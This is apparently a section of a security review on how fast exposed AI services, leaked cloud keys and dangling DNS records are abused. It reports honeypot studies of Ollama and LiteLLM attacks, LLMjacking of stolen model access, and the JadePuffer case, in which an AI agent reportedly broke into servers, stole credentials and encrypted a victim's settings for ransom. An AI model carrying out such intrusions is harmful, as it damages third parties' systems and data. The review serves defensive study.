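More data exist on Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. It listens on port 11434 and has no login by default. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis ran four decoy Ollama servers, two on a commercial cloud and two at a university, for 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. They also cite *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), which counted 152,137 different Ollama servers exposed at some point over 362 days.

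In about 79% of the interactions, visitors only asked which software or models the server had. In most of the rest, they asked the model a question, usually a trivial one such as 7 times 8, which checks that the server works and helps identify the model. A small number of interactions were clearly hostile. Some visitors tried to read password files, install cryptocurrency miners or make the server fetch cloud credentials. One created a model and wrote in its instructions that the system had been hacked, along with a request for a bitcoin donation.

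A compromise is harder to define for these servers than for a database, because a stranger can send questions to the model without breaking in. Doing so uses the owner's hardware, or runs up a bill if the server passes the questions to a paid service. Cohen and Fogel (2026) recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days on decoy AI services and linked some of them to a marketplace for stolen access. According to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, the marketplace sells discounted access to more than 30 AI providers. Some of the access came from model servers on port 8000, the same port as the web server in the opening example.

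A few IP addresses can dominate these counts. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, but two addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days. GreyNoise believes professional attackers were using these two addresses to build a list of targets. It believes a separate campaign, which tried to make servers contact outside machines, was probably run by security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

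Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use their decoys to attack third parties. But the decoys returned prepared answers instead of running a model, so an attacker who wanted a model to do real work would have noticed quickly. The security company Zenity ran a wider range of decoy AI services and did see attackers use them this way. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* describes attackers connecting ready-made hacking agents to hijacked model servers, in one case to target a live website.

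Tool servers, which connect agents to databases and other programs, give intruders more to steal. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers decoys running LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to several AI companies and holds the keys for all of them. Some attackers exploited a flaw in how LiteLLM tests connections to tool servers by submitting a fake server whose start command installed a cryptocurrency miner. The test still reported success. LiteLLM's master key was not in any file, but other attackers knew the software well enough to read the key from memory. On another decoy, an intruder hid a miner in a folder called `.claude`, which an administrator would expect to find on a machine that runs Claude Code. Wiz does not report how many attacks there were or how soon they began.

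A strong password doesn't help against flaws that bypass the login, and attackers now exploit these quickly. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* says attackers used a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of its disclosure. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of attempts on the day the fix came out. A program that was safe when an agent installed it can therefore become a dangerous exposure if left running, even though nothing on the machine has changed.

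### JadePuffer, an attack run by an agent

In July 2026, the security company Sysdig described an attack in which the intruder moved beyond the first server. The attack began with Langflow, a tool for building agents and other software on top of language models. A flaw from 2025 lets anyone who can reach an unpatched Langflow server run code on it without logging in. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, concludes that an AI agent carried out the whole attack. Sysdig considers it the first documented case of ransomware run this way.

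The agent searched the Langflow server for AI, cloud and cryptocurrency keys, copied its database and scanned the internal network. It found a file store that still had its default password and took a file of credentials. It also set the server to contact the attacker every 30 minutes. The server was probably a honeypot. Clark never calls it one, but he mentions a "jail" around it and text planted for the attacker to read.

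The main target was somebody else's production server, which ran a MySQL database and Nacos, a program that stores settings for other software. The agent logged in to MySQL as root, the most powerful user, and created an administrator account in Nacos. When it couldn't log in with that account, it worked out that its script had stored a faulty password and sent a corrected script 31 seconds later. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Its script displayed the encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the settings by paying.

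Clark's evidence that the attacker was an AI includes the speed of these corrections and the long explanations in the code, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. More than 600 separate pieces of code arrived in a short time. How much humans were involved is less certain, because Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions.

Clark doesn't know where the attacker got the root password, and the database server was itself open to the internet, so the forgotten Langflow development server may not be what exposed the company's main database. It is known only to have given the attacker a machine to attack from. The case is better evidence of how much an agent can do after it gets in, and of the danger that an exposed server poses to people other than its owner.

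### How well decoys stand in for what agents leave behind

*Finding Signal in the Noise* (Bodolay, 2026) found that changes in a honeypot's hardware, software and network can significantly alter its results. None of the experiments above was designed to copy a service that an agent had left open by accident. Some of the differences between the honeypots and such a service raise the estimates, and others lower them.

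Passwords have the clearest effect. Attackers in Unit 42's experiment needed only a guess like "admin", and those in Varonis's found "password" after 576 failed attempts. Such guessing would not get past a long random token, so these experiments greatly overstate the danger to a service that has one, unless its software has a flaw that bypasses the login. They understate the danger to the file server in the opening example, because an outsider who finds it doesn't need a password.

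The port also affects how often a service is attacked. Most decoys use a service's standard port because researchers want visitors, and the attacks on Docker show that attackers can be far less interested in the port next to it. Decoy results therefore usually overstate the risk to a service on an unusual port. But a port doesn't stay obscure if the software that uses it becomes popular. Few people had a reason to scan port 18789 before OpenClaw, and by late January Pillar's decoy on that port had visitors within minutes.

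All of Unit 42's decoys were compromised within a week, but even the SSH decoys, which were compromised fastest, lasted three hours on average. A preview may be open for only ten minutes, so for short-lived services the decoys again make the risk look too high. They are a better guide to the risk for services that nobody remembers to close, such as a database that an agent set up on a rented cloud server for a test and left running for a month.

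Researchers also give their decoys public addresses with an open path from the internet. A server on a laptop behind a home router has no such path, and a tunnel with a random address is much harder to find. Using honeypot timings to estimate the risk in either case would overstate it, probably by a lot.

Widely used software is easier to attack automatically than custom software. A script that has worked against thousands of Postgres servers can run the same commands on the next one, but an app that an agent wrote yesterday has its own pages, field names and mistakes. Older honeypot results should therefore overstate the danger to such apps. Being unfamiliar probably protects them less now, because an attacking agent like JadePuffer's can read an error message and change its approach. If such attackers become common, attacks on custom software, and perhaps on everything else, will come faster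 than those measured in 2021.

Decoys can also make the risk look too low. They can measure how soon someone gets in, but they tend to understate what happens next. Some of the more skilled intruders leave when they recognise a decoy, as happened in Santa Barbara, and those who stay find fake customers and limited network access. A real development machine may hold working cloud keys and a connection to the company's other systems, which would give an intruder a reason and the means to continue.

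Finally, companies that sell security products ran many of these experiments, and they have less reason to publish results about decoys that nobody attacked. Varonis did report its two untouched databases, but other companies may have left similar results unpublished. Harmless visitors also get mistaken for attackers, because researchers and search engines send many of the same first requests as criminals. Both problems make published attack figures too high, though they affect counts of "attacks" more than Unit 42's timings, which required someone to log in.

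## Planted-credential experiments: how fast leaked keys are used

Researchers leak keys on purpose and time the first attempt to use them, because the owner of a leaked key can't see anyone copy it. Nearly all of these researchers plant keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, because thieves want these keys and AWS records what people try to do with them.

### How a honeytoken works

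A honeytoken is a decoy credential that raises an alert when anyone tries it. Bourke and Grzelak's *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* describes a system that the software company Atlassian had built by 2018 to produce them in bulk. The system creates a real AWS key with a single rule that denies every action. A thief who tries the key gets an error message. AWS logs the failed request, and a program that searches the log for planted keys sends an alert with the time, the thief's internet address and the attempted action.

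Because researchers leave each key in only one place, the alert also shows where the thief found it. A more precise version of this method can link the person who took a credential to the person who used it. In the University of California bucket experiment, described in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), the researchers changed the decoy password every hour so they could trace each login attempt to whoever had downloaded the document in that hour.

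A first attempt to use a leaked key does no damage by itself. Thieves and researchers both use AWS's GetCallerIdentity request, which returns the account a key belongs to, to check whether the key works. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus, which is developing a monitoring tool for GitHub, put keys in 75 repositories and recorded 139 uses by outsiders. Two addresses, apparently belonging to one operation, made 126 of these, all GetCallerIdentity checks. Another eight came from a machine running TruffleHog, a free program that finds leaked keys and tests them. Only the remaining five, all from one machine, went further and listed the account's servers and databases.

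Some of the people testing keys mean no harm. *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?* (Pack, 2024) describes a student whose key on GitHub triggered so many alerts that he turned them off, but nearly all the attempts to use it came from one company. Services that download and run every new software package can also set off a honeytoken hidden in one.

Honeytokens can also fail to detect thieves. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens*, TruffleHog recognises the free decoy keys that many researchers use and doesn't send them to AWS, so a thief who relies on it would leave no trace. *PHANTOM* (2026) adds that scanners can be tuned to flag keys that look unlike an organisation's real ones. Thieves may therefore have searched a location even if nobody used the decoy there.

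### Tests on GitHub

Researchers have tested planted keys on GitHub more than anywhere else, and the results there are the most consistent. In 2020, Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reported the first abuse after a minute. In 2023, Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air* reported use within five minutes.

Codatus tested a slightly different mistake, a private repository that becomes public. It made each of its 75 repositories public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. The earliest use came after six minutes, and most first visits came after about eight. No outsider used a key from a repository that had been public for only 60 seconds.

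Many of the other keys also went unused. The three groups of visitors touched 32, eight and two repositories, so even with no overlap they reached at most 42 of the 75:

75 − 42 = 33 keys that no outsider used

Fifteen of those 33 were in the 60-second group, so at least 18 of the 60 keys with longer exposure went untouched, although some of them may have been public for only a little over a minute. The fastest use came after six minutes. An average time to use can't be calculated for all the keys because some were never used.

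### Tests across many sites

Three experiments compared GitHub with other places. The earliest, described in Orca Security's *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report*, measured discovery and key use separately over six months. According to TechTarget's *Attackers discovering exposed cloud assets within minutes*, outsiders found Orca's decoys on GitHub within two minutes, its decoy web servers within three, its SSH servers within four and its Amazon storage buckets within an hour. They used the keys on GitHub almost at once, but took eight hours to use those in the buckets and four months to use those in Amazon's container registry, a store for packaged software.

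In 2024, Idan Ben Ari of the security consultancy Cybenari left one key in each of more than a dozen places. *Where is the worst place to leave your secrets?*, prog.world's translation of his account, describes the method, and ThreatDown's *You have one minute to save your leaked AWS credentials* lists the fastest times. Someone tried the key on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, in less than a minute. Nobody tried the keys on the code-hosting sites GitLab and Bitbucket.

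Clutch Security (2024) announced a similar experiment in a press release on 2 December. Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) gives the results by site. Clutch's results agree with Cybenari's for GitHub but not for several other sites, and nobody used the key Clutch planted on npm.

The table also includes several smaller tests. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) describes a single key leaked on GitLab. Truffle Security, which makes TruffleHog, planted one key on each of three code-hosting sites for *Leaked and Still Live*. Entro, another security company, planted working keys with limited permissions on GitHub, Pastebin (a site for sharing text) and Reddit. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* gives Entro's average for the three sites combined.

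| Place | Tested by | Number of keys | Time to first use | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Comparitech | At least 2 | About 1 minute | 2020 |
| GitHub | Unit 42 | Several | Under 5 minutes | 2023 |
| GitHub | Orca | Unclear | Almost at once | 2023 |
| GitHub | Cybenari | 1 | 127 seconds | 2024 |
| GitHub | Clutch Security | Unclear | Minutes | 2024 |
| GitHub, repository made public | Codatus | 75 | 6 minutes at the earliest, at least 33 never used | 2026 |
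| GitLab | Cybenari | 1 | Never | 2024 |
| GitLab | ramimac.me | 1 | None in a week | 2024 |
| GitLab | Clutch Security | Unclear | 1 to 5 days | 2024 |
| GitLab | Truffle Security | 1 | Within an hour | 2026 |
| Bitbucket | Cybenari | 1 | Never | 2024 |
| Bitbucket | Truffle Security | 1 | None in 48 hours | 2026 |
| Docker Hub | Cybenari | 1 | 6.9 days | 2024 |
| Docker Hub | Clutch Security | Unclear | Minutes | 2024 |
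| npm | Cybenari | 1 | Under 60 seconds | 2024 |
| npm | Clutch Security | Unclear | Never | 2024 |
| PyPI | Cybenari | 1 | 119 seconds | 2024 |
| PyPI | Clutch Security | Unclear | Hours | 2024 |
| Pastebin | Cybenari | 1 | 50 minutes | 2024 |
| Pastebin | Clutch Security | Unclear | Hours | 2024 |
| Stack Overflow, Reddit, Quora | Clutch Security | Unclear | 1 to 5 days | 2024 |
| GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit together | Entro | Unclear | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the fastest | 2025 |
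| Public Amazon bucket | Orca | Unclear | 8 hours | 2023 |

### Why places differ

Keys leaked on GitHub are used quickly in large part because programs can search its public feed of new activity for them. According to Truffle Security, GitLab lets outsiders sort projects by recent activity, which takes more work, and Bitbucket lets them filter for new repositories but not for recent changes. Truffle Security counted 43 uses of its planted keys in an hour on GitHub, two on GitLab and none in two days on Bitbucket. ramimac.me adds that thieves also go where most of the victims are, and GitLab hosts far fewer public projects than GitHub.

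Even without the feed, GitHub is easy to search. For *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves queried GitHub's search function every 30 minutes for nearly six months in 2017 and 2018. They stayed within the limits for a single account and still found 99% of the new files that matched their queries.

The same openness helps defenders. GitHub's own scanner reports AWS keys to Amazon, which then applies a quarantine, a policy that blocks some actions but leaves the key working. According to ramimac.me, GitHub delays its public feed slightly to give this scanner a head start. GitLab has a similar scanner but doesn't switch it on by default. In ramimac.me's test with the GitLab scanner on, the quarantine came 22 seconds after a second key was leaked. Unit 42 saw a quarantine within two minutes on GitHub, whereas Codatus waited between 4.5 and nine hours. A key on a quieter site may last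 longer before a thief finds it, but it may also keep its full permissions for longer.

How fast a leaked key is used also depends on its value to a thief. A thief can use an AWS key to rent powerful computers at the victim's expense, and can test the key from anywhere without knowing anything else about the victim. A database password is much less useful without the database's address, and none of these timings measures how quickly someone would try one.

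### Why the studies disagree

Cybenari, Clutch and Truffle Security got very different results on GitLab, and Cybenari's and Clutch's results on Docker Hub, a store for packaged software, differ by days. Chance could explain much of this variation. Bourke and Grzelak leaked a key every half hour for about a week on an unnamed text-sharing site and an unnamed code-hosting site. Outsiders tried only 9% of the keys on the text-sharing site within the week, so a researcher who planted a single key there would have had a 91% chance of reporting that nobody used it.

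The decoys differed too. Cybenari gave its Docker Hub package an enticing name and put the key in the source code of a web app. Thieves may look for keys in only some kinds of package. On npm, the first use of Cybenari's key could have come from a harmless service that ran the package automatically, as security companies did with the package that Claude published on PyPI. Ben Ari acknowledges this problem, but he also saw one address repeatedly use keys from both npm and PyPI, and he considers it an attacker. If the code in Clutch's package never tried to use the key, running the package wouldn't have triggered an alert.

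On a website, a key's exact location greatly affects how soon it is tested. A key in the source code of Pack's online shop was tested only once, after three days. In nelson.cloud's *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site*, a key in a file called `.env` was tested after two minutes. Developers commonly keep passwords and keys in files with that name, so scanners request `.env` from every website they find.

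### From stealing a key to testing it

The time to first use has two parts:

time to first use = time until someone copies the key + time until someone tries it

The delay can come from finding a key or from trying it. On the text-sharing site in Bourke and Grzelak's experiment, each page got about 60 views within minutes, so programs probably copied the keys almost immediately. But the first attempts to use them came 12 to 48 hours later. On the code-hosting site, outsiders used 82% of the keys, each 30 minutes after it was published, give or take 15 seconds. Bourke and Grzelak suspect that new files took half an hour to appear in the site's search results.

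Two tests in 2026 measured only the second part. For *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), the blog CyberDesserts ran a decoy AI server for five days in May with AWS keys in its `.env` file. In the first case, a program requested 1,139 different paths in 19 seconds and took the keys in the process. Another machine on the same network tried them on AWS between 28 and 48 seconds after the theft, too fast for a person to have copied the keys across and tested them by hand.

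CyberDesserts reports six such cases, with delays of roughly 30 to 105 seconds. Only four of them fit the "90 seconds" in the title, and a seventh key went unused for 37 minutes. CyberDesserts counts six independent operators, but three of the thefts used software with the same fingerprint, and a group of near-identical machines tested all three keys. It thinks one operator probably ran those machines, which would leave about four operators. CyberDesserts measured each delay from when a thief read the file, so an owner estimating how long a new server is safe would have to add the time until the first thief arrived.

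The shortest delay in these experiments is ten seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy machines that served AWS keys to anyone who requested the right files. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys and within ten seconds was trying to run an AI model with them. AWS denied all 19 attempts. A machine in Brussels followed the same pattern on 3 September, again after ten seconds. hrbrmstr can't tell whether one person or several ran these machines.

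### Mining cryptocurrency with stolen keys

In 2023, Unit 42 leaked keys with broad permissions and let the intruder use them, because a honeytoken that allows no actions can't show what a thief would do with a useful key. Unit 42 called the intruder's campaign EleKtra-Leak.

The thief's program copied new public repositories and searched them for AWS keys. It seemed to ignore accounts that leaked keys too often, presumably to avoid security researchers, so Unit 42 had to create new accounts automatically and hide each key in a copy of a randomly chosen project. The thief never found the keys that Unit 42 first stored in Base64, a common way of rewriting data as text, but did find later ones stored in plain text.

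AWS applied its quarantine to one of these keys at 13:30:22, and the thief started exploring the account at 13:34:15. The quarantine would have stopped the attack, so Unit 42 repeatedly restored the key's original permissions. The thief's program then made over 400 requests in seven minutes. It checked which regions and machine types the account could use, changed the network rules and started large virtual machines in every region it could reach. Each machine downloaded an encrypted program from Google Drive and began mining Monero.

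Between 30 August and 6 October 2023, Unit 42 saw 474 different miners mining cryptocurrency for the thief's wallet. It believes each was a rented Amazon machine. A thief can start many machines with one stolen key, so the number of victims is unknown. Unit 42 believes some of the other victims had leaked their keys in places GitHub's scanner didn't cover. The campaign had been running since at least December 2020.

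The thief in Comparitech's earlier test behaved similarly. Within a minute of the leak, AWS received more than 1,000 requests to start machines, all of the largest size available. In that case, Amazon suspended the user account immediately.

### Running AI models on someone else's bill

Thieves now also use stolen cloud keys to run AI models. AWS customers can use models from Anthropic and other companies through AWS's Bedrock service, and the account holder pays for every request. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes thieves who sell this access.

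The security company Permiso leaked an AWS key on GitHub on 25 June 2024 and recorded everything people did with it. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that people tried to use Bedrock within minutes. Heavy use began 41 days after the leak, on 5 August, when one thief's traffic rose sharply. Over two days, the account handled more than 75,000 successful requests. Almost all came from a sexual role-playing chat service, and a small share involved child sexual abuse. According to Krebs on Security (2024), the two days cost Permiso $3,500.

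AWS warned Permiso about the leak on the first day and quarantined the key on 1 August, but the quarantine didn't cover Bedrock at the time. AWS blocked the Bedrock activity about 35 hours after it surged, and added Bedrock to the quarantine shortly before Krebs published the story. AWS pointed out that the researchers had deliberately ignored its warnings. An ordinary owner who acted on the first warning would have avoided the bill, since the expensive use began six weeks later.

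In Entro's 2025 test, some thieves examined the account before trying to run AI models. One checked how much the account normally spent, probably to judge its value, and another made nine requests to find out which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run models followed, all of which Entro had blocked. None of the thieves used GetCallerIdentity, perhaps because they knew that defenders watch for it. Permiso found that some thieves also check whether the account's owner records the text sent to the models, and avoid the account if so. Experiments that record this text may therefore miss some thieves.

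The thief in hrbrmstr's test tried Amazon's cheapest text model, Nova Micro. A successful request could have shown that the key was worth selling, or that it could power a service needing many low-cost answers. The same program searched for files holding OpenAI and Anthropic keys, and for the settings files of the coding assistants Claude, Cursor and Aider. The decoys contained only AWS keys, so nobody knows how soon the thief would have tried the others. METR lost $600,000 in credits over three weeks, or nearly $29,000 a day, which shows how much such a key can be worth.

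Stolen keys can also give a thief control of the whole account. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes a real intrusion that started with credentials for a user with limited permissions. In less than ten minutes, the intruder used AI to write malicious code, inserted it into a program that already ran in the account and created new administrator keys.

### Hiding a key after it has leaked

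Making a repository private again does not remove copies that others have already made. In Codatus's test, 38 of the 139 uses, or 27%, came after the repository was private again. The operation behind most of the checks kept testing its stolen keys for a day. Similarly, machines that had never contacted CyberDesserts's decoy server were still trying a stolen key at least 17 hours after the blog had shut the server down.

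Deleting the key from the file doesn't help either, because Git keeps earlier versions of every file. Unit 42 relied on this when it removed each key from view immediately after publishing it, and the thief found the keys in the history. Truffle Security found that replacing the key in the file was still the most common fix, in 33% of the GitLab and Bitbucket repositories with working secrets. In another 2.3%, the owner had deleted or hidden the repository.

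Only revoking a leaked key stops attackers from using it, and many owners never do. Hill (2026), in *Leaked AWS keys*, reports that 88% of 10,616 AWS keys leaked since 2022 still worked. Replacing a key helps only if the new one doesn't leak in the same way. When Clutch replaced some of its keys every hour and leaked the new ones, attackers compromised them at the same rate as before.

### Keys that an agent leaks

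None of these experiments used an agent to leak the keys, but a program that scans GitHub should find keys in an agent's commit just as it does in a person's. If an agent pushes a working AWS key to a public GitHub repository, the owner should expect someone to test it within one to ten minutes. If the agent removes the key in the next commit, the key remains in the repository's history. By the time a developer reviews the work half an hour later, someone has probably tested the key, although Codatus's unused keys show that this isn't certain.

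A leaked key's format can affect whether attackers find it. EleKtra-Leak's program missed keys encoded in Base64, so it presumably would also have missed keys in the screenshots that coding agents posted to GitHub. But that program is from 2023, and current AI models can easily read text in images.

An agent can also print a key while it builds or tests software, and some projects publish the logs of this work. Everywan, summarising research by Truffle Security, lists such logs among the places where working AWS keys have turned up. None of the tests above measured how soon thieves use a key from a log. They probably take longer than with a key from a commit, because their programs have to find and download each log separately. A delay of an hour to several days seems plausible, but this is a guess based on the results for Pastebin and public forums.

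Agents also post directly on public sites. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched posts and comments on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like access keys, from 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key. The search matched patterns, so the count may include made-up examples, and it doesn't show whether anyone tried the strings. Clutch's delay of one to five days on Stack Overflow, Reddit and Quora is perhaps the nearest comparison.

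If an agent starts a web server in a folder with a `.env` file, as in the opening example, the delay before anyone tries the keys depends almost entirely on how soon a scanner finds the server and requests that file. After that, someone may test the keys within seconds.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that the timed experiments used AWS keys, while agents often handle keys for AI companies, databases and email accounts. Pack offers one anecdote about an email password. As a first-year student, he uploaded a script containing the password to GitHub, and strangers were soon trying to log in to the account.

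## Subdomain hijacking and other abandoned names

A forgotten dangling record can lead to a subdomain takeover. Suppose a team at example.com creates a web app called acme-demo on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which gives it the address acme-demo.azurewebsites.net. The team wants a tidier link for customers, so it adds a CNAME record that makes demo.example.com an alias for that address. Three months later, someone deletes the app to save money. Azure makes the name acme-demo available again, but the CNAME record is stored with the company that manages example.com's domain names, and nobody remembers to remove it.

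An outsider who collects names from certificate logs looks up demo.example.com, sees that it points to acme-demo.azurewebsites.net and gets an error. They open an Azure account, create an app called acme-demo and attach demo.example.com to it. Visitors to demo.example.com now see the outsider's page.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a very similar problem in February 2025. Portal and Burton (2025), researchers at the network security company Infoblox, describe the case in *Cloudy with a Chance of Hijacking Forgotten DNS Records Enable Scam Actor*. The name ahbazuretestapp.cdc.gov, apparently left over from a test, still pointed to an Azure site that the agency had abandoned. Somebody created a new site with the abandoned site's name, and links to pornographic videos began to appear in Google's results under the CDC's name.

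### What the name gives a stranger

The stranger first gains the trust people place in the parent domain. Squarcina, Tempesta and colleagues (2020), in *Can I Take Your Subdomain?*, point out that people might be more willing to type their Facebook password at abc.facebook.com than at facebooksite.com. Search engines also tend to rank pages higher on old, respected domains.

The stranger may also receive cookies, small pieces of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to keep the visitor logged in. A site can share a cookie with all its subdomains. If example.com shares its login cookie this way and a logged-in customer opens demo.example.com, the customer's browser sends the cookie to the stranger, who can then use the customer's account. A stranger who controls only static files can read just the cookies visible to scripts on the page, but one who controls the whole web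 server can read every cookie the browser sends. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, tested 10,000 popular domains and found that a hijacked subdomain could steal cookies from 65% of them and login cookies from 23%.

The stranger can also easily get a valid certificate for the name. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, commonly ask an applicant to prove control of a name by putting a file on its website. The stranger passes this test because the name leads to their server. An owner can publish a list of approved authorities, but the stranger can usually open an account with one of them. Frieß and colleagues recommend watching the public certificate logs instead, which can alert an owner within hours if the stranger requests a certificate.

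### Names that could be hijacked

Most studies count vulnerable names rather than attacks. For *All Your DNS Records Point to Us* (2016), Liu, Hao and Wang searched a million popular domains and the subdomains of several thousand popular, university and government sites. They confirmed 791 dangling records that an outsider could exploit and found another 5,982 that were probably dangling. Many belonged to startups that had closed, changed their name or been bought, but still paid for their domain. Others were left over from rebuilt websites and discontinued services. Panera Bread, for example, had stopped selling books with Amazon but still had a record for books.panerabread.com. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had already exploited these records.

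Squarcina and colleagues checked 26 million subdomains of the 50,000 most popular domains and found exploitable problems in 887 domains, including those of CNN and Harvard:

887 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 1.8%

They also found that an attacker can take over a name without waiting for anyone to delete anything. A wildcard DNS record sends every name under a domain to the same hosting company, which is convenient for a team that runs many small sites. Some hosting companies let any customer claim an unused name under that wildcard, even if the parent name already belongs to another customer.

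*DANGLEGEDDON* (2026), a newer report from the domain-data company Silent Push, covers 12,500 domains of organisations that invite security researchers to report flaws. Silent Push found about 16,000 dangling subdomains and automated the takeover of 4,000, or a quarter. Another 7,000 needed a closer look, and the hosting provider's safeguards turned out to protect 5,000 of those. The report doesn't explain what happened with the remaining 5,000 subdomains, or make clear whether the researchers actually claimed all 4,000 names or only had a script ready to do so. They started with Microsoft's services, which they considered the easiest target, so the share may be lower elsewhere.

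Those 5,000 safe names suggest that hosting providers can do a lot about this problem. In 2016, Liu and colleagues thought it would be too expensive for Azure to keep a record of every name its customers had used. According to Portal and Burton, Azure has since added safeguards against takeovers, but these did not protect the CDC's test app.

Silent Push also describes scenarios, far beyond what it tested, in which losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But it says in its report that a hijacked subdomain "isn't itself an intrusion", and that attackers could reach internal systems only if the victim had made other mistakes.

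### Names that were hijacked

Frieß and colleagues were the first to document real hijacks on a large scale. In January 2020, they began monitoring 1.5 million names that belonged to large organisations and pointed to cloud services, and the number grew to 3.1 million by the end of the three-year study. After a couple of months, they noticed that some names that had stopped working were online again, with similar "under maintenance" pages in different languages. There were thousands of other pages behind these.

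Legitimate owners change their websites all the time, so the researchers looked for signs of hijacking in unrelated sites that changed in the same way. Every week they downloaded each site's home page and, if that left doubts, its sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages. They compared these with earlier copies to find groups of sites that had changed similarly within a short time. After inspecting the new content by hand, they wrote a signature that could recognise it elsewhere. One signature matched the misspelling "Comming soon". They discarded any signature that also matched sites they knew to be harmless.

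In 89% of the groups with matching changes, the domain names had different owners and were registered through at least two domain sellers. This makes an innocent explanation less likely, such as one seller updating the advertising on all its unused names. The researchers also notified more than 300 affected organisations, which confirmed the hijacks.

In total, they found 20,904 hijacks on 12 cloud platforms. Most of their analysis covers 17,698 distinct names:

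17,698 ÷ 3,101,992 ≈ 0.6% of the names monitored

The chance that someone hijacks a dangling record must be higher than this figure, because most of the 3.1 million names presumably still led to working services. The study doesn't count how many were dangling. It probably also missed some hijacks. Its signatures work well against people who put the same material on many sites, but a criminal who put one convincing login page on one subdomain could easily have escaped notice.

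Hijackers had at some point used names belonging to 31% of the Fortune 500. The table shows how often the researchers found hijacks on some of the services.

| Service | Names monitored | Hijacks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure traffic routing | 140,183 | 2,980 | 2.1% |
| Azure web apps | 690,779 | 8,347 | 1.2% |
| Azure content delivery | 37,360 | 461 | 1.2% |
| Amazon storage buckets | 1,137,613 | 5,876 | 0.5% |
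| Heroku apps | 30,532 | 146 | 0.5% |
| Azure virtual machines | 565,684 | 983 | 0.2% |

(The paper prints 0.21% for traffic routing, but its own counts give 2.1%, so this looks like a misplaced decimal point.)

Owners corrected many of the records within 15 days of the first malicious page, but more than a third of the hijacks lasted over 65 days, and some lasted over a year. The study counts these times from when the hijack becomes visible. It doesn't measure how long a record had been dangling before someone took it over, so it can't show how quickly outsiders find dangling records.

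### What the hijackers wanted

About 75% of the pages that Frieß and colleagues collected were meant to manipulate search rankings. Hijackers uploaded an average of 31,810 pages per site, mostly about gambling, so that search engines would rank them highly because of the victim's reputation. The pages sent visitors to gambling sites, which paid the hijackers for each visit, each new account and any money spent. Much of the material was in Indonesian. Gambling is illegal in Indonesia, which might explain why its promoters need such methods.

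The researchers found almost no malware, although earlier researchers had expected both malware and stolen logins. A threat intelligence company helped them search leaked data for login cookies, and the search found 83, linked to three hijacked subdomains. Cookie theft may be more common than that, because a thief can collect cookies without leaving a trace on the page, and the cookies expire quickly. Still, an abandoned preview is most likely to end up showing gambling adverts, which are embarrassing but don't let anyone into the company's systems.

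### Why attackers prefer names they can choose

All the hijacks in the study used services that let customers choose the name of their app or bucket. None involved taking over a released IP address, the risk earlier researchers had mostly warned about. According to Frieß and colleagues, one of those earlier studies found over 700,000 domains pointing to cloud addresses that were free for someone else to use.

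The difference is in the effort required. If an abandoned record leads to acme-demo.azurewebsites.net, the attacker types "acme-demo" into a form and knows at once whether it worked. A cloud company hands out IP addresses at random, so an attacker who wants a particular one has to keep requesting and returning addresses until it turns up. Liu and colleagues wrote a program to do this, which collected about 5,000 new addresses a day on Amazon's newer network. If the pool held a million addresses, finding a particular one would take

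1,000,000 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 2 = 100 days on average

The search cost about $0.07 a day, but keeping an address on a running machine cost at least $100 a year. That could be worth paying for a bank's login page, but it is poor value for gambling adverts when thousands of other names are free.

If Azure had added random characters to the name, an outsider couldn't have recreated it by typing it in. Google's cloud gives customers random names, and the researchers found no hijacks there.

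Released IP addresses may not be entirely safe, however. The study's signatures would not detect a patient attacker with one valuable target. Portal and Burton also list Amazon's virtual machine service among the services that the CDC's hijacker abused, and the names Amazon gives those machines contain their IP addresses. Portal and Burton don't explain how the hijacker abused the service.

### The Hazy Hawk campaign

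Infoblox calls the group behind the CDC hijack Hazy Hawk. By May 2025, Portal and Burton had traced it back to December 2023 and found hijacked names at dozens of organisations, including the University of California, Berkeley, Deloitte and Australia's health department. A typical visitor clicked a search result that promised a video. The page showed a blurry picture with a play button, in a design Hazy Hawk had copied from the American broadcaster PBS. Advertising networks then sent the visitor to scams and fake apps that varied with the visitor's device and location. Some pages also asked for permission to send notifications, which would let the scammers reach the visitor again.

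One victim was a French government website for the Olympic Games. The government took the site down after the event but left the DNS record in place, and Hazy Hawk was using the name by November 2024. Websites built for a short event are probably at particular risk, because everyone involved moves on to other work at the same time.

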